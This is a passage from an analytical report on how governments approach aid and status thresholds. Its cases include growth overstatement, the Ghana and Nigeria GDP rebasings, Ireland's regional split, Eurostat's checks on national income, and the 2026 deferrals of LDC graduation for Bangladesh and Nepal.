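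*Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) estimated the link for small areas within five countries and found that it does vary between countries. In Italy and the United States, and roughly in Brazil, 1% more light goes with about 1% more economic activity. In Indonesia and Kenya it goes with substantially less, though the Indonesian estimate rises towards 1% for larger areas. These differences would undermine Martinez's result only if the link differed systematically between democracies and autocracies. They also concern local areas, while Martinez used national totals.

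Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, also tested how much of the data someone would have to remove to reverse Martinez's main conclusion. Removing a carefully chosen 2.8% of the 3,895 observations is enough, and they proved that removing 0.7% or less is not. Critics have overturned some well-known economic findings by removing less than 0.5% of the data, so Martinez's result is sturdier than those, though it still depends on a fairly small number of observations.

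### What changes when IDA eligibility ends

A government that exaggerates its growth can lose access to cheap loans sooner. Suppose a country has an income of $800 per head, and the threshold for losing access is $1,000 after allowing for inflation. With true growth of 2% a year, it would cross the threshold after about 11 years. If it reported 2.7% instead, it would cross after about eight. Reporting accurately would keep it eligible for about three more years, which could be worth a lot of aid.

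In the 2018 draft, Martinez examined low-income countries that were eligible for IDA at the start of the period. While these countries were below the income threshold for IDA, autocracies and democracies showed no difference in how much reported GDP rose with night-time light. The difference appeared only after countries crossed the threshold and could no longer expect the same aid. In the abstract of the 2022 article, Martinez writes more generally that exaggeration grows with the incentive but does not mention aid, so this finding is best attributed to the draft.

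Autocracies seem to have refrained from exaggerating their growth while aid was at stake, and to have started once it wasn't, rather than actively understating it. Below the threshold, their reported GDP rose about as much as that of democracies for the same increase in light. If they had been hiding growth, it would have risen by less. However, the comparison measures only the difference between the two groups, so it would miss understatement common to both.

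Governments well below IDA's threshold could also have a reason not to exaggerate their growth, because they might lose some aid. The 2013 study by Knack and colleagues found that when a country's income rises by 10%, aid from international organisations other than IDA and the main regional development banks falls by about 4%.

Some autocracies may have crossed the Bank's threshold partly because they were already exaggerating their income, rather than starting to exaggerate only after they crossed. The Bank applies the threshold to reported income, so a government that starts to exaggerate will cross it sooner. The true order is hard to establish because both explanations predict more exaggeration among countries that have crossed.

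The IDA finding also complicates some of Martinez's other estimates. The draft uses the average difference between regime types to correct growth figures for 1992 to 2008, which removes Bhutan, Laos, the United Arab Emirates, Sudan and Ethiopia from the 20 fastest-growing economies. But Knack and colleagues do not list Laos or Ethiopia among the countries that crossed the IDA threshold between 1987 and 2010. If autocracies below the threshold do not exaggerate their growth, a correction averaged across all autocracies may lower the figures for those two countries too much.

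Kerner and colleagues also differ from Martinez on what happens when statisticians revise the figures. They found that signs of understatement vanished, but in Martinez's draft the exaggeration persisted. One possible reason is that once the Bank has made its decision, a government has little use for an old low figure and can let its statisticians correct it. But a government that lowers an inflated figure has to admit that past growth was worse than it claimed.

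### Whether poor states can adjust their figures precisely

A government needs a fairly capable statistical office to produce a false figure slightly below a threshold and consistent with the rest of its accounts. *Averting statistical tragedies*, an opinion column in the Inquirer, says a database assembled by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank shows no evidence of systematic political manipulation in the national accounts of low-income countries. Middle-income countries look more problematic, perhaps because manipulation takes some skill.

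This offers only limited reassurance about IDA, because the World Bank's low-income category ends below IDA's threshold. In 2010 the low-income category ended at $1,005 and IDA's threshold was $1,175, so a country about to cross the IDA threshold already counted as middle-income. Martinez also cites research on rich European governments that used creative accounting to get around the EU's budget limits.

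International standards may limit how far a capable statistical office can misreport. The IMF's Special Data Dissemination Standard sets rules on the quality and availability of statistics for countries that want to borrow on international markets. In the draft paper, Martinez found no sign that autocracies exaggerated more than democracies among the countries that had signed up. But governments choose whether to join, and the more honest ones may be more willing to do so.

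It is hard to accuse any one government of deliberately understating its income because growth figures already contain errors. The Inquirer column puts the average error at about 1.5 percentage points, or about $15 for a country with an income of $1,000 per head. A deliberate understatement of that size would look like an ordinary mistake.

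## How can a state stay below a threshold without inventing numbers?

A government can hold down its measured income without falsifying anything. It can choose when to update the national accounts, where to draw regional boundaries and whether to compile a figure at all. It can also object to a method of measurement or apply to join a different category. The change in the figure is usually easy to document, but each choice may have an innocent explanation, so the motive is often hard to establish.

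### Updating the base year

Statistical offices estimate the whole economy in detail only for a base year, then update that estimate with what they can observe annually, such as harvests, tax receipts and company accounts. An industry that barely existed in the base year can grow for a decade and hardly show up in the figures. Rebasing replaces the old base year with a recent one, and statisticians usually add missing industries and better surveys at the same time. The UN Statistical Commission recommends rebasing every five years, according to *Measuring Better*, a guide that Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics issued with its new accounts in April 2014.

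Nigeria had waited more than 20 years to update its accounts, which still used 1990 as their base year. Telecommunications and information services for 2010 were worth 261 billion naira in the old accounts and 4.9 trillion in the new ones, about 19 times as much, because statisticians now counted text messages, internet services and handset sales, and surveyed smaller companies. Film and music, which had no entry of their own before, came to 479 billion naira. Some estimates fell, including the one for oil and gas, which dropped by 42% after the statistics office began taking producers' costs from their annual reports. Nigeria's GDP for 2010 rose by 59.5% and its forecast for 2013 by 89%. The gap widened partly because services, which the old accounts had undercounted most, were growing faster than the rest of the economy.

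In November 2010, Ghana moved its base year from 1993 to 2006. Jerven (2014), in *African growth miracle or statistical tragedy?*, reports that this raised its GDP for 2010 from 25.6 billion to 44.8 billion cedis. Services accounted for 72% of the increase, and again the old accounts had missed mobile phones.

| | Ghana | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new base years | 1993 and 2006 | 1990 and 2010 |
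| Year compared | 2010 | 2013 |
| Rise in GDP | 75% | 89% |
| Income per head, old accounts | $753 | about $1,430 |
| Income per head, new accounts | $1,318 | $2,710 |
| IDA threshold | $1,175 | about $1,200 |

The figures for Ghana are GDP per head, which was close to its GNI per head. Nigeria's new figure is the GNI per head published by the IMF (2015), and its old figure is an estimate made by dividing the new one by 1.89 to undo the rebasing.

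### What the new figures cost

Rebasing moved Ghana from well below IDA's threshold to above it. IDA was the country's largest donor, at more than $250 million a year. *No Longer Poor* (Moss and Majerowicz, 2012) explains that projections based on the old accounts had Ghana leaving IDA in 2022, while the same method with the new figures gave 2015. Before losing access, Ghana would move to harder terms, which then raised the yearly charge from 0.75% to 3.55% and cut the repayment period from 40 years to 25. On a loan of $250 million, the charge would rise from about $1.9 million a year to $8.9 million. The World Bank could also make a creditworthy country repay its old loans faster, and Ghana owed IDA about $1.5 billion.

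The loss was not immediate. A month after the announcement, the Bank's country director told Ghanaian reporters that the money would continue for at least a while, according to MyJoyOnline.

Nigeria's rebasing had much less effect on its standing with IDA. The Bank had already announced in May 2013 that Nigeria would become a "blend" country, which can borrow from both IDA and the Bank's ordinary lending arm (Channels TV, *World Bank To Enhance Nigeria's Borrowing Status*, 2013). Even the old accounts would have put Nigeria above the threshold, at an estimated $1,430, which supports the statistics office's claim that the move away from IDA would have happened anyway.

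Nigeria lost more at Gavi, an international alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries. Lambo (2023), in *Mapping the pathway towards sustainable immunization financing*, gives Gavi's income threshold as $1,580 per head and links Nigeria's exit from the scheme to the rebasing. The old accounts would probably have kept the country below that threshold in 2013, while the new ones put it more than $1,000 above. Nigeria entered the final phase of Gavi support in January 2016 and was due to leave by the end of 2021 (Gavi, 2018).

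Gavi's board then concluded that Nigeria was unlikely to manage without help by that date, because few children were getting their vaccines, diseases were spreading and the economy was weak. It postponed the exit to 2028 (Gavi, *Nigeria Accountability Framework*, 2024). The 2018 proposal to the board included an additional $461 million for vaccines, on condition that Nigeria repaid funds it had misused. Nigeria therefore used an openly agreed extension to recover much of the money it had lost because of its higher income figure.

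The naira's fall from about 450 to about 1,600 per dollar later lowered Nigeria's measured income by more than the rebasing had raised it. By July 2026 the country's GNI per head was about $1,250, according to Financial Nigeria's *Nigeria retains lower-middle income status in World Bank global income update*. That is below the $1,325 cut-off IDA used in the year to June 2026.

### Why both governments published anyway

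Ghana's government had wanted middle-income status since at least 1995, when it launched a plan to reach it within a generation. Under the new accounts, the country reached it a decade early. The new accounts also lowered public debt from 40% of GDP to 24%, which mattered because Ghana had sold a $750 million bond to international investors in 2007 and was reportedly preparing another. But tax revenue looked worse, falling from about 21% of GDP to 13%.

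Ghana had already shown that it cared about status. Moss and Majerowicz note that it qualified for the LDC list in several reviews but declined to join. More recently, the finance ministry expected another rebasing, due by April 2026, to help move Ghana into the upper-middle-income group, according to Africa Briefing's *Ghana to reach higher middle income status*.

Nigeria's statistics office denied that its aim in rebasing the accounts was to make the country Africa's largest economy, although that was one result. It expected the new figures to attract foreign investors and improve Nigeria's standing in financial markets. Public debt for 2012 fell from 19% of GDP to 11% without the government repaying anything. These benefits of looking strong are S in the earlier model, and they were large for both governments.

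Officials may also have expected to lose little aid. Engen and Prizzon (2019), in *Exit from aid*, studied eight countries, including Ghana and Nigeria, that moved from the World Bank's low-income group to its lower-middle-income group. Aid then rose in most of them, often because donors had strategic interests there, but it fell in Ghana. Official finance still grew more slowly than the economies receiving it, which is consistent with the fall in aid relative to GNI that Galiani and colleagues estimated.

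### Whether the long delays were deliberate

Pardee Institute's *Nigeria's GDP Rebase Illustrates Challenge for Many Developing Countries* mentions speculation that Nigeria decided against rebasing in 2000 to protect its access to cheap loans, but offers no evidence.

This explanation is doubtful because Nigeria's income was only about $300 per head in 2004, when IDA's threshold was $865. Even a revision as large as the one for 2013 would have raised it to just $567, still well below the threshold. A bigger economy might still have persuaded lenders that Nigeria could afford harder terms.

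Neglect explains more of the delay. In *Economic Statistics*, Jerven blames governments that had neglected their statistical offices since the 1980s. Nigeria's office drew its samples from a list of about 84,000 businesses, which it had to expand to 852,000 before it could finish the new accounts. *GDP Revisions and Updating Statistical Systems in Sub-Saharan Africa*, by Jerven, Kale and colleagues, also describes rebasing as slow and expensive. Late updates were common across the region. In a survey Jerven compiled in 2011, only 10 of 37 African countries had a base year less than ten years old.

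A finance ministry can't be sure that delaying a rebasing will help it, either. The Nigerian guide lists 24 earlier rebasings in Africa and Latin America, eight of which lowered measured GDP. Botswana's was revised down by 10% and Paraguay's by 11.6%. But a government that sees new phone masts and shopping centres going up everywhere may have a fair idea of which way the revision will go.

Ghana's timetable is more open to suspicion. Its statisticians started work on the new accounts in 2002 and took eight years. The accounts show a GDP per head of $1,232 in 2008, so releasing them earlier could have shown that Ghana was near or above the threshold. Whatever the reason for the delay, it may have prolonged Ghana's access to cheap loans. Jerven's *Development by Numbers* reports almost twice as many observations just below IDA's threshold as just above it, and postponed updates could also explain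 part of that cluster.

### Dividing a country into regions

The European Union reserves its most generous regional funding for regions where GDP per head, adjusted for local prices, is below 75% of the EU average. A country whose national average rises above this line can still qualify for its poorer areas if it puts them in separate regions from the richer ones.

A state can redraw its regions so that part of its territory stays below the threshold, as Ireland did in 1999. The EU had treated Ireland as one region, and its GDP per head had risen well above the funding limit of 75% of the EU average. The government divided the country into a poorer Border, Midland and Western region and a richer Southern and Eastern one, openly aiming to keep as much EU funding as possible. It had also planned to put the counties of Clare and Kerry in the poorer region, but Eurostat, the EU's statistical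 office, refused to accept them there.

Ireland's 1996 census shows how much room the split created. The poorer region had 965,000 of the country's 3.63 million people, or 27%. National income per head is the average of the two regions, weighted by population:

national income = 0.27 × poorer region + 0.73 × richer region

Suppose Ireland's national figure were 90% of the EU average. As a single region, it would be 15 points above the limit. If it were split in two, the poorer region, with 27% of the population, could be at 70% and the richer one at about 97%, because 0.27 × 70 + 0.73 × 97 is roughly 90. The poorer region would then qualify, although nobody's income had changed.

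The Border, Midland and Western region kept full funding for 2000 to 2006, while the rest of the country received transitional support that ended a year earlier. The gain was temporary because the poorer region kept growing and also passed the limit.

Lithuania, Hungary and Poland followed with new regions that came into use in 2018. Lithuania split the area around Vilnius from the rest of the country, Hungary split Budapest from the surrounding county of Pest, and Poland split greater Warsaw from the rest of its province. The European Commission's list for 2021 to 2027 classes all three capital regions as "more developed" and the areas split from them as "less developed". The EU can pay up to 85% of a project's cost in a less developed region, but usually only 40% or 50% in a more developed one.

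Under EU guidelines, regions of this kind should have between 800,000 and 3 million people. Lithuania had fewer than 3 million, so its size did not force it to split. Still, the result is hard to call deceptive. Separate figures for Vilnius and the rest of Lithuania describe the country more accurately than one average does, and the capital has to accept less generous terms. The manipulation, if there is any, lies in drawing the boundary only when the average becomes inconvenient.

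### Waiting for missing data

The Cook Islands, a Pacific country with fewer than 20,000 people, stayed longer on the OECD's list of aid recipients because it had no official GNI figure. It does not belong to the World Bank, which calculates the figures the OECD normally uses. Estimates suggested that the country had passed the high-income line, and the OECD's donor committee was preparing to remove it. The government asked for time to compile its GNI, and the donors agreed to wait. The Cook Islands left the list on 1 January 2020, after the data became available.

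The request had a sound statistical basis because the country depends on tourism, and GDP could have overstated residents' income by counting profits that foreign hotel owners take home. The government also benefited from the delay, but the donors knew about the gap in the data, and any one of them could have blocked the postponement.

A state would benefit more from missing data if the rules kept it in the lower tier until it produced a figure. It could then save money on statistics and keep its benefits. In this case, the donors treated the missing data as a reason for only a limited delay.

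### Objecting to the method

In 2014, China objected to the method behind a new World Bank comparison of 2011 prices, which estimated how much money people in different countries needed to buy similar goods. A dollar traded for 6.46 yuan on the currency market, but 3.51 yuan bought about as much in China as a dollar did in the United States. Converting China's GDP at 3.51 yuan to the dollar raised it from $7.3 trillion to $13.5 trillion, or 87% of American GDP.

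According to the Bank's report on the comparison, China's National Bureau of Statistics had reservations about parts of the methodology. The bureau did not agree to the Bank publishing the headline results for China and did not endorse them as official statistics. The Bank published estimates anyway, with a note explaining the objection.

Many observers suspected that China wanted to avoid looking like the world's largest economy, because others might then expect more of it on climate change or aid. This is plausible, but China's documented objection was to the method. The new estimate also did not move China past any of the income thresholds discussed so far, since IDA, the OECD and the LDC list all use figures based on market exchange rates. A larger figure could even help China at the IMF, because the formula that guides members' voting shares gives some weight to price-adjusted GDP.

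China would have more reason to object to how prices are compared across countries if donors adopted the reform that Ritchie and Kenny proposed for the OECD's aid list. The reform would set the threshold at $25,000 per head after adjusting for prices, which would make China ineligible. The method of comparing prices would then affect China's category.

### Changing category to qualify for debt relief

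Nigeria used IDA's categories to its advantage nine years before its rebasing. In the early 2000s the Bank classed it as a blend country, although it was much poorer than the other 14 in that group. The Center for Global Development pointed out that blend countries could not receive IDA grants and, unlike countries that could borrow only from IDA, were not formally eligible for the main debt reduction programmes.

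Moss, Standley and Birdsall (2004), in *Double-Standards, Debt Treatment, and World Bank Country Classification*, argued that Nigeria met the World Bank's criteria for the IDA-only group. Nigeria's income was about a third of the threshold, and it had not borrowed from the Bank's ordinary lending arm for 11 years. They concluded that reclassifying Nigeria would only recognise how the Bank already treated it in practice.

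The Bank moved Nigeria to the IDA-only group in 2005. Later that year the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments, agreed to cancel about $18 billion of the roughly $30 billion that Nigeria owed its members. Nigeria paid most of the rest.

Nigeria's motive is clearer than in any of the other World Bank cases. Moss and Majerowicz write that its government asked for the reclassification almost solely to qualify for better terms from the Paris Club. Moss had argued for the reclassification himself, so he knew the case well but was not a neutral observer. Nigeria already met the conditions of the rule it asked the Bank to apply, so it did not need to look poorer than it was. Its outdated accounts did understate its income, but an accurate figure would probably still have been well below $865.

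### How Eurostat checks national income

EU members have a financial reason to report a low national income. The largest part of the EU budget comes from payments proportional to each country's gross national income (GNI). At a rate of 0.7%, a country that left €10 billion out of its accounts would pay €70 million less each year. Members also have a reason to report a high income, because EU rules limit government deficits to 3% of GDP, and a larger economy makes the same deficit a smaller share of GDP.

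Under EU law, each country sends Eurostat its GNI figures every year, along with a report on their quality. It must also keep an inventory, a detailed description of the sources and methods behind each part of the accounts. Eurostat compares the inventory with EU accounting rules and sends staff to question the national statisticians. The staff can examine how the statisticians arrived at a particular estimate, such as the value of rents or of undeclared work.

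If Eurostat finds a weakness, it can place a reservation on the figures. A GNI figure normally becomes final after four years, but a reservation keeps the affected part open to revision until the country corrects it. The country then pays or receives the difference for all the years covered, so an omission that Eurostat catches in time only delays a payment.

The largest corrections came in October 2014, after several countries had revised their accounts for many earlier years, partly to resolve reservations. The Commission asked Britain for about €2.1 billion more and the Netherlands for about €640 million. France was due a refund of about €1 billion and Germany about €780 million. Because the payments together cover a fixed budget, a country could receive a refund if its income had risen less than other countries'.

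Britain's prime minister, David Cameron, refused to pay by the December deadline, and EU governments changed the rules so that countries could delay payment until September 2015. Britain's budget rebate then cut its bill by about half. The corrections do not show that British statisticians deliberately kept the earlier figures low, since better methods and sources can also uncover missing income.

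## How have countries postponed leaving the least developed countries list?

The UN's procedure gives a government that wants to stay on the LDC list several chances to ask for more time, so it rarely needs to hold down its income figure. Since 2005 the General Assembly has postponed the exits of seven countries, most recently those of Bangladesh and Nepal in October 2026.

### Where the procedure allows delay

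The two reviews and the preparatory period together normally take at least six years. Between the reviews, UN bodies study how graduation would affect the country. For Nepal, UN DESA lists an assessment of the likely impact, a profile of the country's vulnerabilities and several statements by the government.

Passing twice does not guarantee a recommendation from the CDP. Nepal passed in 2015 and 2018, but the committee waited until 2021 to recommend its graduation, because of doubts that its progress would last. Any recommendation then goes to the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a UN body of 54 member states, which can endorse it or put off the decision.

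The General Assembly sets the exit date and can allow more than the standard three years. In November 2021 it gave Bangladesh, Laos and Nepal five years because of the pandemic, according to the UN's *Graduation of Bangladesh, Lao People’s Democratic Republic and Nepal*. In December 2024, after the pandemic, it also gave Cambodia and Senegal five years. The UN's *Cambodia and Senegal scheduled to graduate from the LDC category in 2029* gives effective preparation and a smooth exit as the only reason.

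A country stays on the list by default until the Assembly sets a date for it to leave, and then it leaves on that date unless someone acts to prevent it. Bangladesh, for example, would have graduated on 24 November 2026 without any further vote (Daily Observer, 2026). A country that objects to graduating is therefore in a stronger position before its date is set.

Countries that already have a date for leaving the list can use a crisis process. The UN Committee for Development Policy (2021) decided to create it after the pandemic hurt all seven graduating and graduated countries it was monitoring. The process lets the committee examine a crisis as it happens, consult the government and propose a response, but the committee only gives advice. A government can also go straight to the General Assembly. Prothom Alo reports that Angola did this with Portugal's help.

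### Bangladesh's request

Bangladesh passed its reviews in 2018 and 2021, so it would normally have left the list in 2024. The UN General Assembly (2021) gave it a five-year preparatory period, which delayed its exit to 2026. In the same resolution, the Assembly noted that the CDP would check in 2024 whether five years was enough. The committee did so and saw no need for another extension.

In late 2025, Bangladeshi business leaders asked a visiting UN team for a five- or six-year delay to the country's graduation from the least developed countries (LDC) list. Mirdha and Byron report in *Private sector seeks six-year delay to LDC graduation* that Bangladesh had LDC trade benefits in 38 countries and that 78% of its exports depended on them. It had signed only one preferential trade agreement, with Bhutan.

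Bangladesh then had an interim government, which had taken over in August 2024 after protesters drove out the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. Khatun (2026) recounts in *Deferring Bangladesh’s LDC graduation and the road ahead* that the government first seemed to favour a delay and then decided against it. Its annual report to the CDP for 2025 recorded progress on income, human assets and vulnerability, according to Prothom Alo (2026).

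An elected government took office in Bangladesh on 17 February 2026 and asked the next day for three more years on the list. LightCastle Partners counts nine shocks behind the request. The UN Committee for Development Policy had already considered four of them in 2024, including the after-effects of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. The other five, which had appeared or worsened since then, included conflict in the Middle East, irregularities in the country's banks and a shortage of money for its 1.09 million Rohingya refugees.

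The most dramatic of these shocks, the war in Iran, began on 28 February, ten days after the government sent its request, and threatened the supply of liquefied natural gas (LNG). Bangladesh buys 78% of its imported LNG from Qatar. The war strengthened the case that the CDP assessed in May, but it can't explain why the government made the request.

The CDP concluded that an extension would be appropriate if Bangladesh made significant progress on domestic reforms. The Financial Express' *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (2026) explains that the committee accepted that a three-year extension would match all five earlier ones. But the committee thought that a country so far past the thresholds would lose by waiting, because its exporters would keep relying on preferences instead of moving into more valuable products. It therefore considered a shorter extension better for a sustainable graduation.

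Bangladesh's finance ministry announced that the CDP had taken a positive position on the country's request for a three-year extension, to November 2029. But the Financial Express reported that the committee did not support the full three years, and Prothom Alo's sources expected an extension of one or two years.

ECOSOC took note of the assessment on 21 July and recommended that the General Assembly act before the exit date. On 29 October the Assembly extended Bangladesh's and Nepal's preparatory periods by the full three years, until 24 November 2029. IANS's *UN extends Nepal, Bangladesh’s LDC graduation preparatory period to 2029* (2026) gives the resolution's number as 81/L.8, the format the UN uses for drafts.

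No country opposed the resolution, according to bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026). Uruguay introduced it for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. France, Canada and the European Union supported it but urged Bangladesh to continue its reforms. Bangladesh's foreign minister presided as that year's president of the Assembly, but this probably made little difference because no country objected.

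Governments had little reason to insist on a shorter period. Three years was the usual length, the cost to any one trading partner was modest, and some members of the bloc may want the same treatment later.

The CDP has few ways to enforce its conditions. LightCastle Partners note that Bangladesh faces no formal penalty if it fails to reform, and that it will graduate in 2029 if it still meets the criteria, regardless of the state of its banks. They consider 2029 a hard deadline because the committee has said it will not support another extension. Angola's case suggests that the deadline could still move, because a government with enough support in the Assembly does not need the committee's.

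### Did inflated statistics make Bangladesh look ready?

The business leaders who met the UN team also argued that Sheikh Hasina's government had exaggerated the country's growth. If so, Bangladesh might have been less ready to graduate than it appeared.

They had some official support for this. In August 2024 the interim government appointed a 12-member panel to examine the economy, and the panel submitted its White Paper in December. According to The Daily Star's *Development narrative perhaps ended up as ‘delusion’*, data professionals at the Bangladesh Bureau of Statistics and elsewhere told the panel that politicians had strongly influenced the GDP figures after 2013. The panel also alleged that a group inside the bureau had worked to keep the economy's performance high on paper.

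Some of the figures were hard to believe. The bureau reported that leather and related industries grew by 54.8% in the 2017 financial year, although the sector's exports fell by 16.3%. It reported growth of 50.5% the following year, when exports fell by more than a fifth. To estimate the output of private transport, it multiplied the number of vehicles ever registered by a fixed amount, and it may not have removed old vehicles from the count.

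The White Paper also cited a World Bank study of how well trade, investment, finance and stability could predict Bangladesh's growth. These factors predicted growth reasonably well in the 1990s and 2000s, but left 3.7 percentage points of it unexplained between 2015 and 2019. This fits the broader finding that autocratic governments tend to overstate growth.

Separately, Bangladesh's central bank disclosed in July 2024 that export figures for ten months of the 2023–24 financial year were about $10 billion too high, because the tax authority had counted some shipments more than once. The UN Committee for Development Policy mentioned both this error and the White Paper in its *2025 Monitoring Report* (2025), but still found that the country met all three criteria with decent margins.

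A rough calculation, starting from the reported income of $2,921 per head and the threshold of $1,346, shows why. Suppose that all 3.7 points of unexplained growth were false in each of the five years from 2015 to 2019. The economy would then be about 20% larger on paper than in reality:

1.037⁵ ≈ 1.20

$2,921 ÷ 1.20 ≈ $2,430

Even if the government had exaggerated annual growth by 3.7 percentage points in all 15 of its years in office, income would still be about $1,690 per head, or 26% above the threshold. That assumption is extreme, since some of the unexplained growth may have been real. If income fell below the threshold, Bangladesh would still qualify for graduation on the other two criteria.

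The White Paper's doubts about poverty and unemployment figures matter even less, because neither is part of the LDC criteria. Corrected export figures could change the vulnerability score, which depends partly on how stable and varied a country's exports are. But Bangladesh would fail the vulnerability criterion only if its score rose from 23.7 to above 32.

Exaggerated growth figures could have mattered more at the first review in 2018, when Bangladesh's income was $1,274 per head, less than 4% above the $1,230 threshold. Without the exaggeration, the country might have missed the income criterion, though it would still have qualified on human assets and vulnerability.

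The CDP was in a good position to know about these doubts because one of its members, the economist Debapriya Bhattacharya, chaired the White Paper panel. A representative of the textile mills said the business leaders wanted graduation deferred, not cancelled. Their complaint about the figures was in effect an argument about readiness, which the criteria do not measure.

### Nepal asks and Laos leaves

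Nepal asked for the same three years in May 2026. Its government's stated reasons included war in West Asia and a World Bank forecast of only 2.3% growth in the 2025–26 financial year. An official told The Kathmandu Post that Bangladesh's request and pressure from Nepali businesses also influenced the decision. According to the newspaper's *Nepal will seek delayed LDC graduation citing economic constraints* (2026), the government itself judged that the country needed at least two to two and a half years.

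The CDP again attached a condition, saying that an extension would be appropriate if Nepal linked it to a clear plan with deadlines for adjusting its transition strategy, according to the UN's *Nepal graduation status*. A disaster later in the year strengthened Nepal's case. The Himalayan Times reported that the organisation Change Initiative wanted the CDP to reassess the country's vulnerability and proposed that Nepal keep cheap finance and climate support until it had rebuilt.

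At the 2024 review, Nepal's income per head was $1,300, just $6 below the threshold. But Nepal qualified to graduate without meeting the income criterion, so its position just below the threshold was a coincidence, and a density test for hidden income would be wrong to count it as evidence.

Some warnings about graduation may have been exaggerated. Nepali officials said that losing trade preferences could affect employment in productive sectors by as much as 35%, IANS reported. The International Trade Centre, a joint agency of the UN and the WTO, estimated in 2022 that Nepal could lose 4.3% of its exports because of tariff changes. Jobs and exports are different measures, and factories that depend on preferences could suffer much more than average, but an export loss of that size seems unlikely to threaten a third of jobs across those sectors.

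Laos left the list on 24 November 2026, according to the WTO (2026). It had the same exit date as Bangladesh and Nepal, and many observers had expected it to get an extension too. In September, Chowdhury (2026) called this highly likely in *United Nations Least Developed Country Category*. Laos was the ninth country to graduate, and 43 remain.

Laos had less to lose from graduating than Bangladesh, which sends about two-thirds of its exports to the EU. Laos sells mostly to Thailand, China and Vietnam, and regional trade agreements cover much of that trade. A fund that helps poor countries to trade will also support Laos for up to five more years, and WTO members have agreed on a three-year transition for graduates.

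### Earlier postponements

The reasons for earlier postponements range from tsunamis to disagreement with the criteria. In the table, the years gained are those beyond a country's previous exit date or, for the 2021 decision, beyond the standard three years. Tuvalu and Kiribati never had an exit date, so their figures count from three years after the CDP recommended graduation.

| Type of reason | Country | Grounds | Years gained | Result |
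|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disaster | Maldives | Indian Ocean tsunami, December 2004 | 3 | Left in 2011 |
| Natural disaster | Samoa | Earthquake and tsunami, September 2009 | 3 | Left in 2014 |
| Natural disaster | Vanuatu | Cyclone Pam, March 2015 | 3 | Left in 2020 |
| Disasters and unrest | Solomon Islands | Shocks that disrupted its preparations | 3 | Due to leave in December 2027 |
| Economic shock | Angola | Fall in oil prices | 3 | No longer qualifies; must start again |
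| Pandemic | Bangladesh, Laos, Nepal (2021) | Recovery from COVID-19 | 2 | Laos left in 2026 |
| Economic and political shocks | Bangladesh, Nepal (2026) | War, weak growth, slow preparation | 3 | Due to leave in November 2029 |
| Objection to the criteria | Tuvalu | Extreme vulnerability; recommended in 2012 | About 11 so far | No exit date |
| Objection to the criteria | Kiribati | Extreme vulnerability; recommended in 2018 | About 5 so far | No exit date |

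Postponements after disasters are the easiest to judge, because no government could have staged the shock and other countries could see the damage. The 2004 tsunami hit the Maldives six days after the General Assembly had approved its graduation. The Maldives, Samoa and Vanuatu each left the list when their three extra years ended.

Solomon Islands is a less clear-cut case because internal unrest contributed to its difficulties. Although unrest is as visible as a cyclone, a government may be partly responsible for it. The UN's *GA resolution on postponement of Solomon Islands graduation from the LDC category* refers to shocks that had severely disrupted the country's graduation process.

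Angola had qualified to leave the list only because oil had raised its income, while its health and education were still poor. When the oil price fell, its income fell too. Its request for a postponement was therefore an early sign of a real problem, since its income later dropped too low for it to qualify at all.

Tuvalu and Kiribati have gained the most time, and neither needed a sudden crisis to do so. Both met the income and human assets criteria but, like other small island states, object that these don't measure how vulnerable they are. ECOSOC has repeatedly put off a decision, and because neither country has an exit date, both stay on the list with each delay.

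This objection has merit because much of Kiribati's income comes from fishing licences, and that income can rise and fall sharply as tuna move. But it would also have applied to the Maldives, Samoa and Vanuatu, which graduated despite high vulnerability scores. If ECOSOC accepted the objection in general, it would be changing the two-of-three rule without saying so.

### Evasion or reasonable caution?

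The critical view of the 2026 requests is that Bangladesh and Nepal wanted to keep valuable benefits and used difficult times as a justification. Both had already received two extra years. Bangladesh relied partly on shocks that the CDP had considered two years earlier, and Nepal asked for a little more time than the minimum in its own assessment.

Nepal cited slow progress on its own transition strategy as a reason to give it more time before graduation. If countries can get extensions because they are poorly prepared, their governments have less reason to prepare. A country could then delay graduation by postponing trade agreements and reforms, without misreporting its income.

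The reforms the CDP wanted from Bangladesh were not going well either. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the share of bank loans that borrowers were failing to repay rose from 30.6% to 32.3%. Tax revenue fell from 7.2% of GDP in the 2024 financial year to less than 7% the next year. LightCastle Partners describe early reforms, such as a World Bank project to strengthen banking supervision, but these have yet to improve the figures.

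Chowdhury considers the extensions justified but points out that every country due to graduate, including Solomon Islands, Cambodia and Senegal, might be able to make the same argument. There will usually be some crisis in the world economy to cite. If any serious crisis is enough to get an extension, the graduation date will depend more on diplomacy than on the criteria.

There is also good evidence for caution. The Daily Star's *LDC graduation* reported that a UN assessment of Bangladesh's readiness found serious gaps and warned that a difficult political transition and a long economic crisis had made graduating riskier. The interim government requested the assessment while it still planned to graduate on time, so it was not simply collecting evidence for a delay.

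Bangladesh's weak banks and low tax revenue suggest that the government had wasted time, but they also mean that it would have had little money to help exporters if Europe raised tariffs. Bangladesh put its likely losses at $17.5 billion of exports a year, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. That is about a third of the goods it exported in 2023, and close to the worst case in UNCTAD's modelling.

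The Atlantic Council sees the requests as a frank admission of what countries would lose by graduating. The economist Abdur Razzaque takes a similar view in *UN CDP's recommendation for LDC graduation extension*, where he calls Bangladesh's request a justified appeal to manage a complex transition and stresses that nobody questions the country's eligibility. He is well informed but not detached, because he worked with the UN team that visited Dhaka.

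Caution is a good explanation for the delays that followed disasters. For Bangladesh and Nepal, the desire to keep the benefits probably mattered at least as much as the shocks. Both governments sought a delay soon after taking office, under pressure from exporters, and Bangladesh made its request before the start of the war that later became its main argument. Still, the reasons they gave were mostly real, and other governments could examine them.

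Bangladesh sought three more years while reporting progress on every criterion, and it had little reason to hide that progress because an open appeal was likely to succeed. If by 2029 either country has made few reforms and asks for a third postponement, the case that it is evading graduation will be much stronger.

### Countries that declined to join

Ghana, Zimbabwe and Papua New Guinea have all met the conditions for LDC status and turned it down. A government that cared only about benefits would have accepted, so prestige seems to have mattered. Voters and investors can take the label as a sign that a country is among the poorest and most fragile in the world.

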